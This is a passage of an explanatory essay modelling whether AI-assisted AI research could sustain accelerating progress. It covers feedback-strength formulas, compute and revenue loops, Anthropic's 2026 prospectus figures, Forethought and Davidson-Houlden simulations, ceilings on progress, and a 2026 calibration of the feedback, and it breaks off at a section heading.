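The factor $1/(1-k)$ is the sum of a series of shrinking gains. An outside improvement of 1% leads to a further improvement of $k$%, which leads to another of $k^2$%, and so on. The total is 2% if $k$ is 0.5 and 10% if $k$ is 0.9. The factor is very sensitive to $k$ near 1, and raising $k$ from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it from 10 to 20.

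Growth takes time to reach the steady rate. Suppose efficiency doubles once a year without any feedback, and $k$ then jumps to 0.9 while training compute stays fixed. With a $\beta$ of 0.4, efficiency would double about three times a year after five years and about six times a year after ten, approaching a steady rate of ten doublings a year. Progress accelerates throughout even though $k$ is below 1, so a few years of acceleration would not show that the feedback can sustain an explosion by itself.

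### When compute growth slows

The leading companies can't keep increasing their computing fourfold a year for long unless the world produces AI chips at a much faster rate. According to Epoch AI's October figures, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The world's total stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI's computing grew faster than that because the company used a larger share of the total.

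Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and their computing grows fourfold a year while the world's triples, they would use about 80% of the total within five years. From then on, they could grow only about as fast as the world's supply. Continued fourfold growth would require the world's yearly spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Otherwise, it expects the leading companies' computing to grow more slowly within a few years. It still expects progress to continue, because even flat spending would keep adding chips for years, and the chips would keep improving.

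In the formula, a slowdown from fourfold to 2.5-fold annual growth would cut the number of doublings a year by about a third. If all the outside inputs slowed this much, the steady growth rate of efficiency would eventually fall by about a third too, at any value of $k$ below 1.

If outside growth stopped completely, the formula's top line would be zero, and progress would depend on the feedback alone. The result then depends on whether $k$ is above or below 1:

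- **Below 1**, progress slows. Take the companies in the table whose training compute is fixed, with $\beta$ at 0.4. Their growth rates would halve in about 3.6 years, whether $k$ is 0.5 or 0.9. Efficiency would keep rising, but ever more slowly.
- **Exactly 1**, efficiency keeps growing at the rate it had when outside growth stopped.
- **Above 1**, progress speeds up. With a $k$ of 1.5 and efficiency doubling once a year at first, the growth rate would double in about 3.6 years, and the equation would reach infinity after about 7.2.

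Steady growth in chips makes progress faster, and if the feedback strength $k$ is already above 1, it makes the acceleration happen sooner. But it can't turn a $k$ below 1 into a lasting explosion.

A fixed supply of compute could also lower $k$. In a simple version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, $k$ is proportional to the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. If experiments and AI researchers are complements and experiments become scarce, experiments take up more of the budget, and better AI researchers add less to progress. A company's $k$ could then start above 1 and fall below it as its AI workforce outgrew its experiments.

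Training compute could limit the feedback in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and others that pretraining algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier-scale runs but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. In an extreme case, capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $T$ is training compute. If $A$ and $T$ are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising $A$ to 1,000 changes nothing until the company also gets more training compute, so $k$ is zero. If capability were simply $A \times T$, it would have risen tenfold.

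But researchers may have favoured algorithms for large runs because computing was growing. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent, and the feedback might then continue.

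## Revenue spent on more compute and better chips

The formula for steady growth treats new chips as an outside input, separate from the feedback strength ($k$). However, AI companies fund part of their chip purchases with revenue from AI. A better model brings in more sales, and some of that revenue goes to chips and training data for the next model. The supply of chips therefore depends on how fast AI improves, so that supply is part of the feedback.

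Let $m$ be the percentage by which revenue rises when capability (algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute) rises by 1%. If a company always spends the same share of its revenue on chips, its training compute will in the long run grow as fast as its revenue. Capability growth at a rate $G$ then leads to growth of $kG$ in efficiency, through better AI researchers, and $mG$ in training compute, through sales. The total is $(k+m)G$, so growth accelerates without outside help if

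$$k + m > 1$$

If $k$ is 0.6 and $m$ is 0.5, neither loop can sustain an acceleration alone, but together they can. Cunningham and colleagues give a fuller condition in which revenue also pays for data, experiments and the compute that runs AI researchers, and each of these adds to the total. If $m$ were above 1, sales and chips could sustain an acceleration even if algorithms never improved.

### One company and the whole economy

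Cunningham and colleagues point out that the output in this loop can mean one company's revenue or a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything its economy produces. A single company can buy far more chips without raising their price much, and it can grow by taking customers from its rivals. The economy as a whole can do neither, and it has to make the extra chips with workers, factories and power that could have produced something else.

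Their figures allow a rough estimate of $m$ for AI companies. Revenue has grown about threefold a year, training compute four- to fivefold and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so capability as defined here has grown roughly 13-fold a year. If better AI caused all the growth in revenue, $m$ would be about 0.4. Anthropic's revenue grew much faster, about 14-fold in the year to the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). With the same growth in capability, $m$ would be about 1. But some of Anthropic's new customers may have switched from other AI companies, and their spending would add nothing to the industry's total revenue.

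For the whole economy, $m$ is probably much lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. People value chatbots at more than they pay for them, but that extra value doesn't become revenue that AI companies can spend on chips.

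### Sectors that speed up one another's research

In a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Davidson and colleagues model the economy as a network in which progress in one research sector makes research in others more productive, as when better chips allow more AI research. Higher output also pays for more research everywhere. In the model, growth is explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

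As Cunningham and colleagues restate it, the condition uses a table of numbers, or matrix, $M$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the percentage by which progress in sector $i$ speeds up when the technology in sector $j$ improves by 1%. Here is a made-up example with software first and chip technology second:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.5 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

A 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.7% and chip research by 0.4%. A 1% improvement in chips speeds up software research by 0.5% and chip research by 0.6%. Growth in either sector would fade without the other, because a 1% improvement in a sector's own technology speeds up its research by less than 1%.

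If software improves by 1% and chips by 0.8%, software research speeds up by 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.1%, and chip research by 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88%. Each research speed rises by 1.1 times as much as the technology it improves, so both percentage growth rates go up. This multiple is called the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix, and growth is explosive if it is above 1.

Two sectors that would each fade alone can pass this test together if the links between them are strong enough. Software falls 0.3 short of 1 and chips fall 0.4 short, so the product of the shortfalls is 0.12. The product of the links is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, which is larger, so the pair passes. If both links were 0.3, their product would be 0.09 and the pair would fade. It would also fade if better software helped chip research but better chips did nothing for software, because the product of the links would be zero however strong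 the first link was.

Passing the test doesn't mean progress speeds up right away. Suppose software efficiency in this example first doubles in six months and chip efficiency in two years. Software progress then slows for more than two years, losing about a fifth of its pace, while chip progress speeds up. Software regains its original pace after about six years, and the equations reach infinity after about fourteen. Someone who measured only software for the first two years would conclude the feedback was too weak.

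### A singularity within six years

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account of the same research by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, explains that the test needs only three kinds of information: the share of national income that goes to workers, how quickly returns diminish in each research sector, and the share of tasks that AI has automated in each. If AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, growth would become explosive once that share reached 13%. Automating 8% would double long-run growth, so the effect rises steeply near the threshold. Automating chip research has several times the effect of automating the production of final goods, because returns to chip research have diminished more slowly.

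Their best-known result comes from a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, in which a singularity arrives within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors.

The simulation's six years start at full automation of software research, which no company has achieved. The simulation also assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between the tasks done by people and those done by AI, so the tasks left to people never become a bottleneck. Ord's theorem implies that any minimum cycle time would rule out the singularity. The simulation still suggests that growth could become extremely fast within a few years of full automation.

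Davidson and colleagues think bottlenecks matter, but they find that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The outcome then depends on how quickly people's share of the work shrinks, which is also one of Tadepalli's two conditions. Davidson and colleagues also warn that if the loops only just pass the threshold, output may take many decades to diverge. Anton Korinek, one of the four coauthors, did this research at the University of Virginia and has since joined Anthropic.

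### Designing chips and building them

AI could increase the supply of computing by designing better chips or by building more of them. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note by the research group Forethought, estimates how likely each loop is to sustain accelerating progress by itself once AI does all the work in it. To do this, it extends the measure $r$ from software to chips. The numbers in the last column are judgements, and Forethought calls the whole note rough.

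| Loop | What AI improves | Estimated returns ($r$) | Chance that it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | algorithms and other non-hardware methods | around 1, possibly slightly higher | about 50% |
| Chip technology | the design of chips and of the machines that make them | comfortably above 1 | about 65% |
| Chip production | the number of chips, through robots that build factories | robustly above 1 | about 80% |

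The estimate for chip technology starts from historical data, which give an $r$ of about 5 for all research inputs. The research effort behind Moore's law has risen about 15% per doubling, which implies nearly the same number. Forethought then assumes that thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, which lowers $r$ to about 3. It doubles this to about 6 because better chips also allow more capable models, then cuts it to about 4 because good ideas will run out. It lowers the figure again, without giving a new number, because some experts expect current chip designs to approach physical limits. Nearly every step after the first is a guess, which may be why an $r$ so far above 1 comes with a chance of only 65%.

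In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so if the robots also improve their own technology at all, output more than doubles. Scarce raw materials could prevent this, but Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

Forethought combines loops by adding their values of $r$. These add up, as $k$ and $m$ do, because every loop increases the same supply of AI labour. Forethought estimates a 75% chance that software and chip technology together would sustain acceleration, and a 90% chance for all three loops. If the three chances in the table were independent, the chance that at least one loop would be enough by itself would already be 96.5%. Forethought's figure for all three together is lower, probably because it expects them to succeed or fail together. For example, every loop would be weaker if extra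 intelligence did little for research.

These estimates cover whether progress would speed up at all, not how soon. The loop with the best odds is probably also the slowest, because it requires developing robots that can build chip factories and then building the factories. The estimates also exclude regulation and other human decisions to hold AI back, so Forethought's overall probabilities would be lower.

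### Who pays for the compute

Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026 ahead of a planned stock-market listing, gives the clearest view yet of the economic loop inside one company. The next table shows how much of the company's operating costs its sales covered, calculated from figures in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Operating costs covered by sales |
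|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | 11% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | 36% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | 96% |

In two years, Anthropic went from relying almost entirely on investors' money to nearly covering its own costs. It made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of that is a non-cash accounting charge. The charge arose mainly because the company's rising value made the notes that investors can swap for its shares more valuable.

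These accounts also depart from the simple formula, in which spending on compute grows as fast as revenue. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose about fourfold in a year, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion, while its revenue rose 14-fold. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that this spending fell from 201% of revenue to 55%. Investors had paid for compute before the sales came in, and revenue now exceeds the compute bill.

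In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as showing that it has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. He also describes "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as Anthropic's core business plan, and notes that the company's growth slowed in the third quarter.

Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to computing over about a decade. A New York Times tally that includes conditional agreements puts the total at up to $807 billion. Spread evenly, these totals come to $50–80 billion a year, but sales at the second-quarter pace would bring in about $46 billion a year. Anthropic therefore needs more growth, more investment or both to meet its commitments. Amazon and Google are large shareholders that also sell Anthropic computing, so some of what they invest comes back to them as revenue.

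US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus but allow unaudited interim ones. The half-year and quarterly figures, including the first operating profit, are therefore probably less reliable than those for 2024 and 2025. OpenAI has delayed its listing until 2027 and hasn't published comparable accounts, so outsiders can't check whether its sales cover a similar share of its costs.

### Money from other businesses

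The companies that build most of the data centres are much larger than Anthropic, and they pay for the data centres mostly with income from other businesses. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Not all of this is for AI, and the plans can change.

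A Reuters analysis adds Oracle to the group. In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, $14 billion more than their operations brought in, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left over. Their operations include advertising, online shopping and office software, so much of the money for the new chips comes from customers who weren't buying AI. For these companies, the economic loop still depends largely on AI revenue they expect to earn.

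The gap is widening. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports from the companies' filings that the five spent $31.8 billion more than their operations generated in the latest quarter, and that only Microsoft covered its spending from operations. The others used reserves or raised money. Meta, for example, is trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

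Investors are getting nervous about the spending. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to spend more. AI customers seemed more confident. When PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large US companies between May and July, none planned to cut their AI budget. Customers' confidence matters more for the loop in the long run, but investors can stop the spending sooner.

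### Delays, power and the size of the economy

Investors matter so much because revenue takes a long time to turn into computing. A company has to order chips, wait for a data centre, train a model and sell it before it can spend the revenue on more computing. Suppose a dollar of computing earns enough to buy $1.50 of new computing, but this takes two years. Computing then grows by only 22% a year. Even if it took one year, growth would be 50%, far below the fourfold annual growth in OpenAI's computing. Only money paid in advance can support growth that fast, and if investors stopped providing it, growth would slow to what revenue could fund.

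Some delays remain even when companies have the money. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Local opposition also stops some projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 US data-centre projects cancelled for this reason in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth cancelled in three years. The $85 billion is about 12% of what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026 alone, so opposition has probably slowed the build-out only a little so far.

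Cunningham and colleagues also list electricity among the possible limits on computing. In a power shortage, even a company with unlimited revenue would have to wait for power plants and grid connections. Better chips would help because they do more computing with the same electricity. This is one reason the chip technology loop could matter even if the world couldn't build data centres any faster.

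The last limit is the size of the economy. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 equals more than 2% of US GDP (roughly $32 trillion), or about 0.6% of world output. If it kept growing by 84% a year, it would reach a tenth of today's world output in less than five years and exceed all of it in less than nine. Bank of America expects somewhat slower growth, to as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), an Italian news report. At that pace, spending would reach a tenth of today's world output in about six years.

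Halperin, one of the economists behind the six-year simulation, calls this running out of GDP. A company or an industry can outgrow the economy for a while by taking a larger share of it, but once that share stops rising, spending on chips can grow only as fast as output. Falling chip prices would still let compute grow faster than spending. For spending to keep rising by 84% a year at a fixed share, AI would have to make the world economy grow by 84% a year. The loop would then depend on whether AI can speed up production in the rest of the economy.

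## How far progress can run before it reaches a ceiling

The size of the economy limits spending on chips, and every other input to AI progress has a limit too. Kurzweil, whom Ord quotes, found it hard to explain how infinite knowledge could come from "a finite world".

A process with a limit can still go a long way before reaching it. Moore's law must end before transistors reach the size of atoms, but it has already produced about twenty doublings, a roughly millionfold increase. If gains converge, there is a ceiling, but convergence alone doesn't determine how high it is or how quickly the company gets there. The ceiling was 7.4 times the starting level in one earlier example and 22,000 times in another.

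The ceiling's height matters most relative to human ability. If it were just above the best human researchers, an explosion would end with a very large supply of AI researchers slightly better than any human. Eth and Davidson doubt that the ceiling is so low. They argue that we were only the first species on Earth able to do science, which is no reason to think we are the cleverest possible one.

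### Kinds of ceiling

A fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so one of them must be the best at AI research. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) guesses how far away that program is by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and it assumes that GPT-6 would need about 10<sup>29</sup> to train, 100,000 times as many. It then allows for software that learns far more efficiently than a brain, which brings the total possible efficiency gain to a factor of about 10<sup>12</sup>.

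The note makes similar estimates for hardware. All of them set aside regulation and other human constraints.

| What improves | Room for improvement | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Software on fixed chips | about 10<sup>12</sup> times, possibly more | the best possible learning method |
| Chip technology of the present kind | about 200 times | current ways of making chips |
| Chip technology of any conventional kind | about 10<sup>6</sup> times | Landauer's limit, the least energy that erasing one bit of information can take |
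| Number of chips, powered from Earth | about 300,000 times | solar energy that people could capture on Earth |
| Number of chips, powered from space | about 10<sup>14</sup> times | all the energy the Sun gives off |

These factors multiply. Software and conventional chip technology together would allow a 10<sup>18</sup>-fold increase in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The hardware figures are based on physics and energy statistics, so they are much more certain than the software figure.

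Progress could also stop far below these limits, because a particular architecture may run out of improvements long before it matches the best possible program. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (Zenil, 2026) analyzes language models that repeatedly train on generated data, and argues that no singularity is near unless developers add a different method, symbolic model synthesis.

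Data is another possible ceiling. AI researchers can write better algorithms for the same chips, but they can't find another source of training data as large as the internet. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the worry that AI will need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion but probably wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

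The last possible ceiling is a limit on what intelligence can achieve. Nobody plays noughts and crosses better than a careful child, because perfect play is easy, and even a brilliant weather forecaster can't make up for missing measurements. If choosing the next experiment in AI research were partly like this, making researchers cleverer would stop helping at some point, even if more efficient software were still possible. I know of no estimate of where that point lies, and one would be hard to produce without an agreed scale for intelligence.

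### A simulation with a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 simulation for Forethought includes a ceiling on progress. The simulation starts when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This increases research labour 900-fold, while the company's computing power stays fixed.

In the equation behind the simulation, having 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times faster, makes progress about 15 times faster. The extra researchers multiply the pace by about 2.8, and the faster thinking multiplies it by about 5.5. The gain is far below 900 times because the copies get in one another's way and experiments still need chips. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would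 already have found some of the easy improvements. They assume that software previously doubled every three months, so at the median the first doubling after automation takes about 11 days.

Software progress depends on $r$, the returns to software research. Its starting value ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. If $r$ stayed constant, any value above 1 would make software growth accelerate to infinity. In the simulation, $r$ instead falls by a fixed amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling, so it is at half its starting value after half of the possible doublings.

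Progress therefore starts to slow when $r$ falls below 1, which can happen a long way from the ceiling. If $r$ starts at 1.2, this happens after only a sixth of the possible doublings. The next table shows when it happens for three starting values and three distances to the ceiling.

| $r$ at the start | Ceiling 10<sup>6</sup> times away | Ceiling 10<sup>11</sup> times away | Ceiling 10<sup>16</sup> times away |
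|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10-fold | 70-fold | 460-fold |
| 2.4 | 3,200-fold | 2.6-million-fold | 2-billion-fold |
| 3.6 | 22,000-fold | 88-million-fold | 360-billion-fold |

Each entry is how much software improves before progress begins to slow. In the middle of the top row, which uses the median values, the feedback raises the pace by only about 13%, and nearly all the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump.

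The distances are Davidson and Houlden's range, 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup>. They assume that the first fully automated researcher takes 100 to a million times as much computing to train as a human does. They also list reasons why learning could be more efficient than a human's. For example, people take in very little data for the size of their brains (a possible gain of 10 to 100,000 times), and better teaching material might help by a factor of 3 to 300. Multiplying these and the other gains gives 10<sup>4</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup>, and they cut the top to 10<sup>10</sup> because some of the gains may overlap. Multiplying the result by the gap in training compute gives the full range.

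### Years of progress in one year

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges. They found about a 60% chance that an explosion would produce at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce at least ten years of progress in that time. The chances of the same amounts of progress within four months were about 40% and 10%.

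A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, with software and computing power each contributing half. Since computing power is fixed, three years of progress in one year takes six years' worth of software improvement. An eightfold jump in the pace of software improvement would be more than enough if it lasted all year, so $r$ only has to be high enough to keep the pace from dropping too soon. Ten years of progress in one year requires software to improve at 20 times the old pace, which usually takes a high $r$ and a distant ceiling as well as a large jump.

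Every run of this simulation has a ceiling, so progress always levels off, but most runs still produce at least three years of progress in one year. Three years of progress is about the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

Adding time for retraining barely changes the results. In a version where AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to about 30%, although that version also starts with a higher $r$ and a more distant ceiling. Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress could easily be more than three times as fast as today and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not reach 30 times today's pace without a radically new approach.

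### Are the inputs just guesses?

One critic objected that the paper looked much more rigorous than its evidence justified. For instance, the paper guesses that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm could be worth a factor of 3 to 30. The critic asked why the factor couldn't be 300 or 3 million. Known physical limits don't rule out either number.

Davidson largely conceded the point about that factor. He had asked people how software might improve on the brain and how large each gain might be, then had others review the guesses. He agreed that the true uncertainty was wider than the simulation's and added warnings to the paper. But he defended the method, arguing that the model is only four lines of code and anyone can put in different numbers. He also argued that some evidence limits the answer, such as signs that $r$ may already be below 1.

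He then tested how much the ceiling mattered by making the top of its range a million times higher. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year hardly changed, while the chance of at least ten years rose by about ten percentage points. So the 60% figure depends mostly on the initial jump and on $r$, and the 20% figure is much more sensitive to guesses about the ceiling. The size of the initial jump is also partly a guess.

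Past progress isn't enough to determine how much room is left. The computing needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which is tiny next to a factor of 10<sup>11</sup>. But that drop measures the savings at a fixed level of performance, and such savings must run out fairly soon, since no software will make a pocket calculator as capable as an expert. The simulation depends on how much better a model could become with the same computing, and there is much less data on that.

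### A forecast of less than tenfold

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect a much smaller explosion. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that bottlenecks as strong as those in US manufacturing would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. At the recent pace of AI progress, a tenfold gain in effective compute takes about a year.

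The formula for research effort in the section on compute shows why the run would be so short. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 and equal weights on researchers and experiments, a 1% increase in researchers at first raises research effort by 0.5%. If $\lambda/\beta$ is a generous 3, progress accelerates as long as that figure stays above a third of a percent. It falls to that level, and the acceleration ends, once the AI workforce has grown fivefold.

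Erdil and Barnett give other reasons to expect a bottleneck:

- AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental computing and the fastest software progress of the software fields they compare, at three to four times a year each. They take this as a sign that experiments matter.
- Programming libraries, and more recently language models, have automated much of the coding in research without any dramatic acceleration in science.

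The second point is weaker than it looks. Automating some tasks leaves people as the bottleneck on the rest, but full automation would remove that bottleneck. Erdil and Barnett call the evidence low-quality and say they can't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more. They think a software singularity would be about as likely as not if experiments weren't a constraint.

Epoch AI has also published a more open view, *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, which calls it "quite plausible" that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated all AI research, and finds that the bottlenecks don't clearly seem strong enough to prevent this. Its disagreement with Davidson and Houlden is mainly about the elasticity, which they set at exactly 1. At that value, a shortage of experiments slows progress but never caps it.

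### Growth spurts

An explosion can also stall because AI is good at improving only part of the system. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. In their example, a model needs two algorithms, and the computing costs of the two add up:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Here $A$ is overall efficiency, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the efficiencies of the two algorithms. Suppose both start at 1, and AI can improve only the second.

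| Efficiency of the second algorithm | Overall efficiency | Second algorithm's share of the computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1% |
| unlimited | 1.00 | none |

If two algorithms each use half the computing and only the second improves, even unlimited progress on it can only double overall efficiency. While the second algorithm still uses a large share of the computing, the feedback may be strong enough for progress to accelerate. The feedback weakens as that share shrinks, even if AI is still improving the algorithm rapidly.

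The stall ends if AI learns to improve the first algorithm too. Suppose the second algorithm is already 100 times better, and AI then makes the first 100 times better. Overall efficiency rises about fiftyfold, from 0.99 to 50, whereas the earlier improvement to the second algorithm only doubled it. A company in the middle of this process would see its gains shrink almost to nothing shortly before it made its largest ones.

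A spurt can also end because an algorithm is near its ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, the low-level code that carries out calculations on a chip. A kernel running at 50% efficiency can improve at most twofold, however good the AI researchers are. They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, as in making models run faster, and less with new architectures, which take many resources to test. They suggest recording which kinds of algorithm AI-assisted research improves most.

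Tadepalli finds a similar ceiling in the research process itself. If people must still do a share $h$ of research tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can raise research capacity by at most

$$h^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

With the baseline elasticity $\sigma$ of 0.61, research could speed up by at most about 6 times if people do half the tasks, 370 times if they do a tenth, and 130,000 times if they do a hundredth. This ceiling rises as AI learns more tasks, so at any point it applies only to the AI systems available then.

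### Can a new paradigm move the ceiling?

Chips can probably improve a long way before they reach a ceiling. By the estimates in the first table, chips of the present kind could improve about 200-fold, and a different technology that approached Landauer's limit could be more than a million times better than today's. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further.

Software is less clear, because a new architecture can bring researchers closer to the best possible program for a given set of chips but can't change what that program is. Davidson and Houlden's ceiling already allows for learning methods better than the brain's, so in their simulation a new paradigm would mostly slow the fall in $r$. They don't model sudden paradigm changes or the possibility that the current approach stops working soon after full automation. They say their results therefore understate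 the chances of both very large and very small explosions.

Rapid progress after a new method appears is poor evidence that the ceiling has moved, because the easy ideas in a new field come first and the method might only reach the old limit sooner. A better test would be to train both methods on the same data with several different amounts of computing. If the new method always needs a tenth as much computing to match the old one, it offers a one-time tenfold reduction in computing. If the old method levels off however much computing it gets, while the new one keeps improving, the new method has passed a limit of the old one.

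The second sign of a new paradigm would be a lasting drop in the research effort needed to double efficiency. If each doubling had been taking more work than the last, several in a row should now take less work than before. This comparison should hold chips and staff steady, because growth in either could also explain the improvement.

Small tests can understate the value of a new method. The transformer, for example, brings its largest gains in large training runs, so a company that tested it only at small scale could easily have missed most of its value. A fair comparison today would also require very large runs of the older method, and companies have little commercial reason to pay for those.

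## What measurements in 2026 say about the strength of the feedback

A distant ceiling matters only if the feedback is strong enough to carry progress towards it, which requires a feedback strength ($k$) above 1. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into their own condition for self-sustaining acceleration and concluded, very tentatively, that AI's help with AI research was still too weak to meet it but was getting stronger.

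### The calibration

In their calibration, $k$ is the product of three numbers:

$$k = \rho \times u \times q$$

The first parameter, $\rho$, is the return to research. It is set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled every year.

The last, $q$, is how much capability rises when algorithms improve. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. Comparing models' scores with their training compute gives about 6.5 points per natural-log unit of compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. Their model treats better algorithms as equivalent to more compute, so the same figure applies to both.

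The middle number, $u$, is the proportion by which research effort rises when the AI gains one point. They had almost no evidence for it, so they calculated how large it would have to be for $k$ to reach 1. With $\rho$ at 1 and $q$ at 6.5, $u$ would have to be 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

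They then made a rough estimate of the real figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. A year later, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which gives

$$k \approx 1 \times 0.09 \times 6.5 \approx 0.6$$

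At that value the factor $1/(1-k)$ is about 2.4, so the feedback would eventually more than double the pace set by growth in researchers and chips. $k$ would have reached 1 if the reported productivity gain over those 16 points had been roughly tenfold.

### How fragile the estimate is

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as with no AI. Anthropic expects the true gain to have been somewhat lower. The calibration also mixes two models, since the poll was about Mythos Preview and the 16-point figure is for Opus 4.8.

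A bigger difficulty is that research effort depends on experiments as well as on each person's output. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this but don't adjust the 9%, which they treat as an upper estimate. If staff time has a weight of one third and computing two thirds, a fourfold gain in staff output raises research effort by only about 59%.

There are also errors in the other direction. The calibration uses an estimate that pretraining algorithms improve threefold a year, while one estimate for all the methods that go into a model is tenfold a year. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the benefit of each point has probably been rising. The table changes one assumption at a time.

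| Change to the calibration | $k$ | Factor $1/(1-k)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| Staff are twice as productive with AI, not four times | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| Staff time has a weight of one third in research effort | 0.19 | 1.2 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.2 | none, since growth sustains its own acceleration |
| The whole productivity gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.2 | none, for the same reason |

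The value used for $q$ is better measured, but it would be lower for a company with a fixed stock of chips if new algorithms mostly help very large training runs. There is also little information on how much computing power recent models used, so the comparison behind the 6.5 uses mostly models from 2024 and earlier.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a second way to estimate $u$, which gives a lower value. Older research on trading training for running time implies that one more point on the index is worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies of the same AI researcher. The effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. If the share is 10%, $k$ is between 0.1 and 0.2. For $k$ to reach 0.6 this way, companies would have to spend 30–60% of their research budgets on running AI researchers. No company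 publishes the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate of 0.6 is therefore best read as evidence that $k$ was probably not far above 1 in mid-2026.

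### What the laboratories count

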